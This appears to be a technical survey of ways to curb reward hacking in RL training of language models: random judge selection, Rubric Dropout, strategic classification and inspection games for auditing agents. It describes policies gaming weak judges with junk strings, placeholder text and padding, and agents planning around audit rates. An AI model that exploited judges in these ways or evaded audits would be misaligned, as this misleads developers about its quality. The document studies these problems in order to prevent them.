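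Clipping rewards can also break the equivalence. Suppose a lenient judge scores 90% of responses and gives a hack 1, while a strict judge scores the other 10% and gives a hack −3. The hack averages 0.6, less than the 0.8 that honest work earns. If the developer's code raises all negative rewards to zero, the hack averages 0.9, more than honest work. Averaging the judges' scores before clipping would have kept the hack's reward at 0.6.

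A pass mark has a similar effect, but it can make drawing one judge work better than averaging. Suppose a response earns 1 if it scores at least 0.75 and 0 otherwise. Hack 2's mean score is 0.85, so under averaging it passes every time, just like honest work. Under the coin flip it passes only when A marks it, so it earns 0.5 on average, while honest work still earns 1.

Careless randomization does the most harm in best-of-n, because picking the highest of many scores also picks the luckiest draw. Suppose a model writes four honest answers and four copies of Hack 1, and the developer flips a coin separately for each response to choose its judge. The hack wins if judge A marks at least one of its four copies, which happens 94% of the time. With one coin flip for the whole set, it wins half the time, and with the mean of both judges it never wins. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language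 Models* (2025) keeps the judge unchanged and instead selects a response at random, with better odds for those that score higher. In a set-up modelled on that of Coste and colleagues, the right amount of randomness in this selection kept the true reward close to its peak, while under ordinary best-of-n it peaked and then fell somewhat.

Finally, the equivalence applies to the best possible policy, and training usually stops before reaching it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest reward a policy could reach at each distance from the original model, and GRPO and PPO stayed well below it at every distance tested. The final policy therefore depends on the path training takes.

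During training, drawing one judge at random can reinforce a hack less than averaging both. Suppose a prompt is so hard that seven of eight responses score 0 with both judges, and the eighth is a junk string that scores 1 with judge A and 0 with judge B. Averaging gives the string 0.5. Because the other scores are all 0, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation then gives the string the same advantage as a score of 1 would. With a coin flip, the string gets that advantage only when A is drawn, so it receives half as much reinforcement on average. Taking the lower of the two scores gives it none.

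Halving the reinforcement for a hack could be enough to keep the policy from learning it during a short run. Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepted every answer that lacked the usual box around the final result, and the policy began to exploit it at step 150, after about 300 accepted responses. If a coin flip had sent half of those responses to a judge that rejected them, reaching 300 acceptances would have taken roughly twice as long. In a longer run, the policy would still have learned the hack, unless honest answers had started to earn more in the meantime.

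### When the evaluator can afford only one judge

The game-theoretic case for randomness is stronger, but it applies to a particular kind of evaluator. Suppose the policy can write Hack 1, which fools only A, or its mirror image, which fools only B. An evaluator that always uses A will end up giving Hack 1 a score of 1, and one that always uses B will end up giving the mirror image a score of 1. If a coin flip decides which judge is used, each hack averages 0.5.

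The *minimax theorem*, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, generalizes this to games with a finite number of moves in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. A player that chooses the right probabilities can announce them before the other side moves and do no worse on average than if the other side had announced its probabilities first. Without randomness, the player who moves first can lose a great deal, as the evaluator does here when it commits to A.

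In this example, honest work scores 0.8, so both hacks have a lower expected score as long as the evaluator draws A between 20% and 80% of the time. With more judges, a hack that scores 1 with the judges it fools and 0 with the rest has an expected score equal to the probability of drawing a judge it fools. If it fools three out of four equally likely judges, its expected score is 0.75, which is still less than the 0.8 for honest work.

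The theorem compares mixing with the other available options, but an evaluator that can run both judges on every case can also take the lower score, which gives both hacks zero. Random draws are therefore most useful when the judges, such as human experts or very large models, are so expensive that the developer can afford only one per case.

### What theorems about classifiers add

Researchers have studied the same choice in image recognition. An *adversarial example* is an image that someone has changed very slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. A defender can try to prevent this by keeping several classifiers and drawing one at random for each image. The attacker knows the classifiers and the probability of drawing each, but not which one will be drawn.

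*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui et al., 2020) proves that a random mixture of classifiers can beat any deterministic classifier when there are two classes, the attacker doesn't randomize, and attacking carries a penalty. In the simplest version, the attacker gains 1 for fooling the classifier and loses λ, a number between 0 and 1, for each image it changes. The defender takes any classifier, finds the best attack on it, and finds a second classifier that is the best reply to that attack. The defender then uses the first classifier with a probability α greater than both λ and 1 − λ, and the second the rest of the time. An attack that fools only the second classifier succeeds with probability 1 − α, which is less than λ, so the attacker's expected gain is smaller than the penalty.

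In experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a two-classifier mixture got 55% of images right under attack, compared with 42% for a single classifier with standard adversarial training. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) shows that some attack algorithms can miss a successful attack on a mixture even when one exists, so the 55% may overstate the mixture's robustness.

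Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, let the attacker change images for free, up to a fixed size of change. They derive an exact formula:

error rate of the mixture = average error rate of its members − average matching-penny gap

Both error rates are measured under attack. The *matching-penny gap* is the probability of drawing a classifier that the attacker could fool with some change to the image, minus the attacker's highest probability of success with any single change. In the example of Hack 1 and its mirror image, the policy can fool either judge, so the first probability is 1. Any single response fools only one of them, so the second is 0.5, and the gap is 0.5. If one response fools every judge that can be fooled, the gap is zero and mixing does no better than the average member.

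The formula also shows when adding a weaker member helps. Suppose one classifier has an error rate of 30% and another has 50%. Their average is 40%, so an even mixture beats the better classifier only if the gap between that average and the mixture's own error rate is more than 10 percentage points. Adding a judge with different blind spots can therefore still raise the error rate if it has too many of them.

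With two classes and free attacks, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also prove that the defender never needs randomness if it can combine its classifiers freely. Any random mixture can be converted into a family of fixed rules, each of which answers yes if the mixture's probability of yes is above a threshold t. The mixture's error rate is at least as high as the average error rate of these rules over all values of t, so at least one rule is as good as the mixture. For two classifiers, the useful rules are "yes if either says yes" and "yes if both say yes". The second is the pass-or-fail version of taking the lower score.

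This result doesn't contradict Pinot's, because Pinot's attacker is penalized for attacking. But it fails with more than two classes, where the best classifier is sometimes a randomized one. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) uses graph theory to study that case. Some fixed combinations are also bad. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) constructs two classifiers whose average is easier to attack than either one alone, whereas a random draw is never worse than its worst member.

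A judge that only passes or fails a response is a two-class classifier, so the theorems are a reasonable analogy. They don't apply exactly, because an attacker makes small changes to a given image, while a policy can write any response.

### When gaming the evaluator has a cost

The cost of cheating matters even more in *strategic classification*, the study of decisions about people who can change the information used to judge them. For example, a student might take a test-preparation course that raises their score without making them a better student. In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, Braverman and Garg (2020) ask when a university would do better by admitting some applicants at random.

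In their simplest example, half the applicants are qualified and score 2, and the other half are unqualified and score 1. An unqualified applicant can raise their score to 2 at a cost of 0.5, and admission is worth 1. If the university admits everyone with a 2, all the unqualified applicants raise their scores, and the university is right about only half of the applicants. No other fixed rule does better. If the university instead admits everyone with a 2 and a random half of those with a 1, raising a score increases an applicant's chance of admission by 0.5 and costs 0.5, so applicants gain nothing by it. The university is then right about 75% of the applicants.

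Most of this benefit disappears when cheating costs little. If cheating costs c, the university has to admit unqualified applicants with probability 1 − c to stop them from cheating, and its accuracy is 0.5 + c/2. When c is 0.1, its accuracy is only 55%.

Braverman and Garg prove a general version for a single score. They assume that cheating doesn't change who is qualified, that lowering one's score is free, and that raising it in one step costs no more than raising it in several. They judge a rule by the university's accuracy minus what qualified applicants spend on raising their scores, and show that at least one of the best rules gives nobody a reason to cheat. Such a rule raises the chance of admission gradually as the score rises, so that no change in score gains an applicant more than it costs.

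If only accuracy matters, a fixed rule is sometimes enough. In another of the paper's examples, scores run from 1 to 100, applicants with at least 50 are qualified, and each extra point costs a third of the value of admission. Setting the bar at 52 sorts everyone correctly, because going from 49 to 52 costs as much as admission is worth. But qualified applicants with 50 or 51 must bear the cost of raising their scores. Randomness improves accuracy when the university can't raise the bar far enough, as in the example with only two scores.

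The university also has to keep its promise to use the random rule. Once nobody cheats, it can see who is qualified, and it would do better to reject everyone with a 1. Braverman and Garg prove that this temptation exists whenever a random rule is more accurate than every fixed one. They suggest making the scores themselves noisier, for example by limiting the information the university receives, because that is harder to reverse. In some of their examples, a fixed rule with noisy scores is more accurate than any fixed rule with exact ones. A developer can commit more easily, since the training code makes the draw.

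The disincentive to cheat is harder to reproduce in training. Writing "Thought process:" in place of a solution carries no inherent penalty and is usually easier than solving the problem. The nearest equivalent is the KL penalty, which lowers the policy's reward for responses that the original model would rarely have written. That penalty is small for hacks the original model already produces often, and training finds those hacks first.

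## Scoring on a random part of the rubric

A developer with only one judge can still randomize which criteria count. Yang and colleagues call their method for this *Rubric Dropout*, after *dropout*, a common technique for training neural networks. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each step, so that no unit comes to depend on any particular other unit. Rubric Dropout switches off a random subset of the rubric's criteria in the same way.

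### The algorithm

The medical rubrics in Yang's training data have about 30 criteria on average. At each training step, for each prompt:

1. The judge marks every response on all the criteria, in one call per response.
2. The training code picks a random fraction *f* of the criteria to ignore, but always keeps at least three.
3. Each response earns the weight of the kept criteria that it meets, divided by the total weight of the kept criteria.
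4. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages and updates the policy.

Evaluation always uses the full rubric. Dropout doesn't change the number of judge calls, because the judge still marks the ignored criteria.

The choice of which criteria to keep is called the *mask*. The code derives it from the prompt's identifier and the step number, so all responses to a prompt get the same mask within a step. With separate masks, GRPO would compare scores based on different criteria, which can rank the same responses differently. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) split each rubric into random halves and ranked the same responses by each half. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was only 0.27 on medical prompts and 0.22 on science prompts.

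Sharing the mask also means that the division in step 3 doesn't affect the advantages, because GRPO's own rescaling cancels it. For example, if the kept criteria have a total weight of 20, responses that earn 12 and 10 points get rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and GRPO computes the same advantages from the points as from the rewards. Yang and colleagues prove this for any divisor that depends only on the mask.

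### What dropping criteria does to the advantage

Their next result, which they call Observation 1, concerns a response's lead over its group. Let w(k) be the weight of criterion k. Let d(k) be 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, minus the share of the group that meets it. With the full rubric,

lead = sum over criteria of w(k) × d(k)

Dropout multiplies each term by a random number that is 1 with probability 1 − f and 0 with probability f. Such a number has a mean of 1 − f and a variance of f(1 − f). If the code drops each criterion independently, the variances add up, so

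average lead = (1 − f) × lead with the full rubric

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × sum over criteria of [w(k) × d(k)]²

Scoring on a random part of the rubric shrinks every response's average lead by the same factor, which makes no difference once GRPO rescales the group. It also adds noise, which is greatest for responses that win by a single criterion. Suppose one response leads by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. With f at 50%, both lead by 2 points on average. The first leads by 4 half the time and by nothing the other half, a standard deviation of 2. The second has a standard deviation of 1, and its lead disappears only when all four criteria drop out, which happens once in 16 draws.

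Noise slows learning, so Yang and colleagues suggest that dropout holds back single-criterion tricks more than it holds back broad improvement. They call this "motivating intuition" and not an established mechanism, and the formula leaves room for doubt. As with drawing one judge at random, dropout doesn't change what is favoured on average. The formula also doesn't distinguish tricks from good answers. A response that is the only one to tell a patient to call an ambulance wins by a single criterion and gets the full noise, while a long, generic answer that picks up undeserved credit on a dozen criteria gets very little.

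GRPO's division by the standard deviation may contribute more to the effect. Suppose three of four responses tie and the fourth beats them on one criterion. With the full rubric, the fourth response's advantage is +1.73. With half the criteria dropped at random, it is +1.73 when that criterion is kept and 0 when it isn't, an average of about 0.87. If the fourth response wins on four criteria instead, its advantage is +1.73 whenever at least one of them is kept, an average of about 1.62. So a trick that satisfies one criterion gets roughly half as much reinforcement as a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues note that Observation 1 describes the advantage before this division, but they don't work out what the division adds. In real groups the responses differ on many criteria, so the contrast would be weaker.

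### Results with dropout

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science prompts, with 16 responses per prompt. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the gold judge. Every 20 steps, both judges also scored the policy's responses to prompts from outside the training data: 1,000 from HealthBench-Hard, which has rubrics written by physicians, and 368 from ResearchQA.

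With the full rubric, the largest medical policy reached its best gold score, 31.2, at around step 240. The score then declined while GPT-4o-mini's own score kept rising, to 72. To measure the damage, Yang and colleagues averaged the gold scores from steps 400 to 600:

| Model size | Medical, full rubric | Medical, 30% dropped | Medical, 50% dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, 30% dropped | Science, 50% dropped |
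|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science, the 8-billion-parameter policy fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Yang and colleagues continued these runs and the matching medical ones for two passes through the training data, and the policies trained with dropout stayed ahead.

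The gains were largest on criteria that require substance. At step 600, the gold judge accepted 31.3% of context-awareness criteria with the full rubric and 44.0% with half dropped, while the share for communication criteria barely changed (35.4% and 35.9%). On science, the share for criteria that require comparisons rose from 41.9% to 55.9%. Late in training, the dropout policies' responses stayed more varied, while the full-rubric policies wrote mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. On science, every full-rubric response reached the length limit.

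GPT-4o-mini still gave the dropout policies nearly full marks. On the medical training prompts, the largest model earned 98.0% of the full rubric without dropout and 97.6% with half dropped. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that dropout does not hurt performance on the training task. The result also means the policy learned to satisfy the weak judge on almost every criterion, even though each counted only half the time. The gold judge rejected much of that credit. With dropout, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and the gold judge rejected fell from 40.4% to 37.2% on medical prompts, and from 37.3% to 29.5% on science.

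The judge's errors may explain why science showed both the steeper decline and the larger gains. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that, on similar prompts, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted criteria 10.3% of the time in medicine and 19.8% in science, so a science policy could gain more undeserved credit.

### How much to drop

Yang and colleagues tried five dropout rates on the largest medical model:

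| Criteria dropped | None | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 28.2 | 28.7 | 29.2 | 28.5 | 30.1 | 27.7 |

With 60% of the criteria dropped, the policy did worse than with the full rubric. The noise formula can't explain this, because f(1 − f) is 0.24 at both 40% and 60%. Yang and colleagues think that too few criteria remained to cover what makes a good answer. The shortest medical rubrics have eight criteria, and dropping 60% of them leaves three.

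Dropping a criterion is also cruder than changing its weight. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that many important criteria are useless for training at a given moment because the policy always or never meets them. Their method, POW3R, gives extra weight to criteria on which the current responses differ. In their own tests, POW3R beat ordinary GRPO in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps.

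In Yang's medical test, however, POW3R got the lowest gold score of any method, 27.0, and the largest share of undeserved credit, 42.2%. This is plausibly because the verdicts on a criterion vary most when half the group passes it (if a share p passes, the variance is p(1 − p)). A criterion therefore counts the most when a trick for passing it has spread to half the responses, just as the policy is learning to exploit it.

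The comparison may be unfair to POW3R, though. Yang's version left out the smoothing that the original applies between visits to a prompt, and it couldn't balance the criteria by category because the data had no category labels. POW3R also learns faster, so its policy may have been further into its decline by step 400. Its best score, 31.0, was about the same as the other methods'. Yazdani and colleagues, who used GPT-5.5 as the judge, found that POW3R scored 0.9 points higher than ordinary GRPO on average across four datasets.

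### When criteria repeat each other

Rubrics often have several criteria that cover the same point. One question in the medical data is about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Four of the 16 criteria in its rubric concern the anatomical reason the injury becomes rare in older children, and one of those four requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity".

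If r criteria reward the same habit and each drops out independently with probability f, the probability that all of them drop out is f^r. For three criteria and f at 50%, that is 12.5%. (If the code drops exactly 15 of 30 criteria, it is about 11%.) Otherwise, at least one remains and still rewards that habit.

*Block Dropout* groups similar criteria into blocks and drops or keeps each block whole, which raises the chance of removing the requirement from f^r to f. Yang and colleagues build the blocks once, before training, with a model that measures how similar two sentences are. They also replayed different masks on saved verdicts for eight science prompts. Dropping half the criteria independently removed only about 20% of the variation in reward between responses, and they estimate that dropping blocks would remove about 30%.

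In training, Block Dropout beat ordinary dropout in all six combinations of model size and subject, by 0.8 to 2.8 gold points. Yang and colleagues ran each method a second time only for the 4-billion-parameter medical model, where the gain was largest.

### One run per condition

The two runs with ordinary dropout scored 26.2 and 23.1, and the two with Block Dropout scored 25.1 and 25.9. The 2.8-point gain comes from comparing the later run of each. Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower in the earlier runs, and its average is less than a point higher.

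The result for ordinary dropout also depends on which of these two runs is used. The table above uses the earlier run, which scored 26.2 and gives dropout its largest medical gain, 3.0 points over the full rubric. The later run scored 23.1, just below the full rubric's 23.2.

Two identical set-ups therefore differed by 3.1 points, more than any medical effect in the table and more than the whole range of results in the dropout-rate test (27.7 to 30.1). The best dropout rate could be 30%, 40% or 50%, and the poor results at 60% and with POW3R could be due to chance. The largest model's science gains of 6.4 and 7.0 points are harder to attribute to chance, but Yang and colleagues didn't repeat any science run, so the normal variation between science runs is unknown.

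In all six combinations of size and subject, the full-rubric run scores lowest of the three or ties for lowest. If dropout made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 700 tries. With the later medical run, the pattern fails in one combination, and a result at least that consistent would happen by chance about once in 56 tries. So dropout probably helped in these experiments, but how much it helped on medical prompts is very uncertain.

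### Stopping early instead

Dropout hardly changed the best score that each policy reached. The largest medical model peaked at 31.2 with the full rubric, and at 30.9 and 31.5 with dropout. On science, the peaks were 67.5, 69.4 and 69.8. A developer who stopped the full-rubric medical run at its peak would have had a model that scored higher than the dropout policy's later average of 30.1. (A peak is the luckiest of about 30 measurements, so 31.2 is probably a little too high.)

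To stop training at the right time, the developer needs a sign that quality has peaked. GPT-4o-mini's score doesn't provide one because it keeps rising. Running a gold judge every 20 steps would work and would cost much less than using that judge for every reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that needs no stronger judge. The policy writes ten responses to each prompt with the rubric in view, and the developer compares how probable the policy finds those responses with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to write such responses without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where a panel of three frontier models gave the policy its highest score.

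Dropout might only delay the decline, in which case stopping training early would make dropout unnecessary. To test this, Yang and colleagues compared policies at the same level of undeserved credit instead of at the same step. If dropout only delayed the decline, their gold scores would then be equal. When GPT-4o-mini was over-crediting 40% of the medical criteria, the policy trained on the full rubric had a gold score of 28.5, and the one trained with half the criteria dropped had 31.3. On science, at 35%, the scores were 50.8 and 52.5. These are again single runs, and both differences are smaller than the 3.1-point gap between the two medical runs with identical set-ups.

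Dropout does have a practical advantage over early stopping, because a developer who stops too late loses less. This could matter in a long training run that covers many skills, where quality may peak at different times for different skills.

### A test by another team

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, used Rubric Dropout as a baseline for a method of their own. They trained Qwen3-4B for 600 steps with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and eight responses per prompt, and averaged the scores from steps 400 to 600:

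| Benchmark | Full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | FRDA (their method) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2.0 (chat) | 67.4 | 68.7 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 79.6 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 83.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 40.7 | 43.9 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench (medical) | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.3 | 55.7 |

Dropout beat the full rubric on every benchmark, by 1.3 to 4.2 points. Xia and colleagues report no repeated runs, but they had no reason to exaggerate the results of a method that competes with their own. The GPQA Diamond result is particularly useful because its multiple-choice questions have known answers, so the gain doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

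In these runs, however, dropout also raised the peak scores, by 1.6 to 3.5 points, so early stopping alone wouldn't have captured the gain. Dropout didn't noticeably reduce the decline after the peak. On HealthBench, the late average was about 1.5 points below the peak with the full rubric and about 2 points below it with dropout. The gain therefore doesn't look like resistance to late reward hacking, the benefit Yang and colleagues describe. Perhaps dropout also helps a policy learn more generally useful habits, as ordinary dropout does in neural networks.

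Xia and colleagues noticed that some kinds of criteria are much more common than others, so a policy can raise its total score while getting worse at something that few criteria cover. In their chat run, the scores for concise writing fell steadily as the total rose. Their own method, FRDA, addresses this without randomness. It sorts the criteria into categories such as factual reliability and communication style, computes a group-normalized advantage within each category, and averages the results. FRDA clearly beat dropout on chat and science, and roughly matched it on medicine, where the categories were already better balanced. Averaging the categories' raw scores without first normalizing each one did worse on chat than using the unmodified rubric.

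### When a random half costs something

Yazdani and colleagues sampled criteria for a different purpose, to save money. Their judge scores each criterion in a separate call, so scoring a random half of them halves the number of calls. With ordinary GRPO, this lowered the share of test criteria met by an average of 2.3 percentage points across four datasets, compared with scoring every criterion.

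This doesn't contradict Yang's results, because dropout had little chance to help in this set-up. GPT-5.5 is a much stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini, so there was probably less undeserved credit to exploit. The team also chose its checkpoints by validation score, which is a form of early stopping, and tested the policies on the same kind of rubric they were trained on. That leaves dropout's drawback, which is that it discards information. A good judge scores each criterion accurately, so the policy learns less when it trains on only half of them.

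Choosing the half more carefully recovered most of the loss. Yazdani and colleagues built a model that estimates how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good responses from poor ones. They used these estimates to pick half the criteria and compute the reward, and came within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with full marking. The selection is no longer random, though, and like POW3R it concentrates on the criteria that currently separate the responses.

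Scoring on fewer criteria can also give more information about each one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) has the judge compare responses on one criterion at a time instead of giving one verdict on the whole rubric. If a rubric has K equally weighted criteria, an overall verdict gives on the order of 1/K² as much information about any one of them as a separate comparison does, or about a hundredth with ten criteria. This result applies to judges that give a single overall verdict. In Yang's experiments, GPT-4o-mini gave a separate verdict on each criterion, so dropout had less potential to help in this way.

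### The trade between criteria

A policy can make up for missing an important criterion by meeting several easy ones, whether it trains on all the criteria or a random half. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as the main fault of rubric rewards in medicine. Its experiments use the same family of models and training data as Yang's, with three runs per method. After ordinary rubric training, Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria for whether the response made the right decision for the patient fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

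Shortening the answers by 42% didn't help. Grouping the criteria, and giving credit only when a response met every criterion in a group, recovered about a third of the loss without changing their wording. The full method, ProRubric, also adds conditions that void a group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the physician score to 36.8, which is still well below the untrained model's score.

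Like ProRubric, Block Dropout groups related criteria, but it drops them together instead of requiring the policy to meet them together. The policy can still make up for missing one criterion by meeting another. If a rubric gives equal weight to sending a patient to hospital and reminding them to drink water, both criteria drop out equally often and earn the same reward on average. A developer could exempt the most important criteria from dropout, an option that Yang and colleagues mention but didn't test.

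## Inspection games: why a predictable inspector loses

Random judges and Rubric Dropout act on a policy that training pushes towards whatever scores well on average. An agent that reasons about its chance of being checked can also plan around the inspector, and the inspector can anticipate those plans. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) dates the first serious analyses of this situation to the early 1960s, when the US arms-control agency commissioned studies of how to verify treaties. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later applications, including auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

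In an *inspection game*, one player chooses whether to comply with a rule or violate it, and the other chooses whether to check. The example here sets the gain from an unseen violation at 1 and measures everything else against that:

| | The inspected party complies | The inspected party violates |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector checks | Inspector −0.2, inspected party 0 | Inspector −0.4, inspected party −4 |
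| The inspector doesn't check | Inspector 0, inspected party 0 | Inspector −1, inspected party +1 |

The inspector loses 0.2 by checking someone who complied and 0.4 by catching a violation, because the inspector would rather the violation had never happened. Missing a violation loses the inspector more than 0.4.

### Solving the game

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. This game has no equilibrium in which both players act predictably. If the inspector never checks, the other side violates, and the inspector then does better by checking. Once the inspector always checks, the other side complies. Checking is then a waste, so the inspector stops and the cycle starts again.

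The only equilibrium is therefore *mixed*, which means that both players act at random with particular probabilities. Let p be the probability of a check. Complying earns the inspected party 0, while violating earns on average

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 4 = 1 − 5p

The two are equal when p is 20%. The party would always violate at a lower rate and always comply at a higher one.

Now let q be the probability of a violation. The inspector's average payoff is −0.2 × (1 − q) − 0.4 × q from checking and −q from not checking. These are equal, at −0.25, when q is 25%. So in equilibrium the inspector checks 20% of the time, and the other side violates 25% of the time.

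This is a poor result for the inspector, who would lose only 0.2 by checking every case if the other side complied. But an inspector who is free to change course wouldn't keep checking people who always comply, and the other side knows it.

### Announcing the rate and hiding the draw

Suppose the inspector makes a binding promise to check 21% of cases at random. A violation then has an average payoff of −0.05, so the other side complies. The inspector's only loss comes from the checks and averages 0.042. As the promised rate falls toward 20%, this loss approaches 0.04, less than a sixth of what the inspector loses without commitment.

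The announcement works because the inspected party has to decide before it knows whether this particular case will be checked. If it knew the draw, it would comply in the cases with a check and violate in all the others. An inspector who checks every fifth case on a known schedule does the same number of checks as one who picks 20% at random, with much worse results:

| Inspector's rule | What the inspected party does | Inspector's average payoff |
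|---|---|---|
| Never check | Always violates | −1 |
| Check every fifth case on a known schedule | Violates in the other four | −0.84 |
| Check 20% at random, without commitment | Violates 25% of the time | −0.25 |
| Always check, with commitment | Complies | −0.2 |
| Check 21% at random, with commitment | Complies | −0.042 |

An inspector who isn't sure how much the other side gains from a violation, or how much it minds the penalty, should promise an inspection rate well above the estimated minimum needed to deter violations. At a promised rate of 30%, the inspector loses 0.06. At 19%, violating is slightly profitable, so the other side always violates and the inspector loses about 0.89.

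The promise also has to be credible, because once everyone complies, each check lowers the inspector's payoff by 0.2 and finds nothing. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) describes a solution that Michael Maschler studied in 1966. The inspector lets a "roulette wheel", or another device whose probabilities the other side can verify, decide whether to check, and so can't quietly stop checking.

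Without commitment, the game predicts that violations will keep occurring. The book chapter *Inspector Leadership* points out that, in practice, inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases. The game with commitment predicts this, but honesty alone would produce the same pattern.

The 20% threshold also holds, without any announcement, for a policy that responds only to average reward. The training code also has no incentive to skip audits, unless the developer trains the auditor too. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains both models, which have a mixed equilibrium of the same form.

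### The penalty paradox

Without commitment, a harsher penalty doesn't reduce violations and only makes the inspector check less often. Suppose the penalty doubles from 4 to 8. A violation now has an average payoff of 1 − 9p, so the inspected party is indifferent when the inspector checks one case in nine, or about 11%. The violation rate stays at 25% because it is still the rate that makes the inspector indifferent, and the inspector's payoffs haven't changed.

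With commitment, the harsher penalty does help, because the inspector can promise to check just over 11% of cases instead of 20%. This cuts the cost of full compliance from 0.04 to about 0.022.

Tsebelis (1990) stated the paradox in the title of a paper on crime and policing, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*. He recommended changing police incentives instead of raising penalties. In the example, if the inspector lost 0.1 instead of 0.2 by checking a complier, the violation rate would fall from 25% to about 14%, and the inspector would still check 20% of the time.

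Critics have mostly attacked the assumptions. *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilds the game using findings from mostly British studies of criminal justice, and concludes that the severity of punishment may affect offending, though less reliably than rewards for people who obey the law. In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) replied to alternative models. He gave each side incomplete information about the other in one model and more than two strategies in another, and in both, penalties still changed only what the police did.

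*Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) makes the more specific objection that the players' payoffs aren't independent of each other, especially in tax evasion. The paradox requires the inspector's payoffs to stay the same when the penalty rises, but they change if the inspector keeps the fines.

Avenhaus's model of ticket checks on public transport in Munich shows what happens then. A passenger either pays the fare or risks a fine, and the transport association collects both. In equilibrium,

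probability of a check = fare / fine

probability of riding without a ticket = cost of a check / fine

With a fare of 3, a fine of 60 and a cost of 1.5 per check, inspectors would check 5% of passengers and 2.5% would ride without a ticket. Doubling the fine halves both rates. Fare dodging falls because each dodger caught now brings the inspectors twice as much, so half as many are enough to make checking worthwhile. The paradox therefore applies only to inspectors who gain nothing from a larger penalty.

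In the model, fines also exactly cover the cost of the checks. In 1997, however, Munich's city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, although Avenhaus says the actual rate of checks was roughly the fare divided by the fine. He thinks one reason is that the checks weren't purely random. Habitual fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors before the inspectors could check them. The inspectors also took too little account of differences in how often, when and how long passengers travel.

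### The paradox in the laboratory

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested the paradox with 196 people playing for real money. Half of them could steal from another player, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. The other half could each pay 5 points to inspect one potential thief, and earned 10 for catching a theft. The penalty for getting caught was 6 points in 15 of the rounds and 25 points in the other 15.

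In theory, the higher penalty should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%. In the experiment, inspections fell by less than predicted, and theft fell too.

The two departures are consistent with each other. With the high penalty, the inspectors kept checking more than they should have, which made stealing worse on average than not stealing, and with the low penalty they checked too little. Rauhut and Junker simulated imperfectly rational players and conclude that penalties deter people because people aren't the perfect strategists the theory assumes. The players may also have needed more time, since Rauhut (2009) found in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* that players learned only slowly in an experiment with the same roles and number of people.

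The game's second odd prediction is that paying inspectors more for each catch should reduce crime without increasing inspections. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) tested this with 200 people. Crime fell, but inspections rose. In both experiments, people responded to the other side's incentives, as the theory predicts, but also to their own, which contradicts it.

It is unclear how much of this applies to AI agents. An agent that reasons better than the people in these experiments might come closer to the theoretical equilibrium. A developer who relied on harsh penalties without committing to an audit rate would then get less deterrence than Rauhut and Junker's results suggest.

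### Missed violations and false alarms

So far, every check has caught every violation. If checks can miss, what deters is the probability of detection, and the condition for compliance becomes

probability of a check × probability that a check catches the violation > gain / (gain + penalty)

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, the right-hand side is still 20%. If a check catches half of all violations, the inspector has to check more than 40% of cases. If it catches only 15%, even checking every case isn't enough. The developer can then raise the penalty or improve the check. But if the auditor can't detect a hack at all, no audit rate or penalty will deter it.

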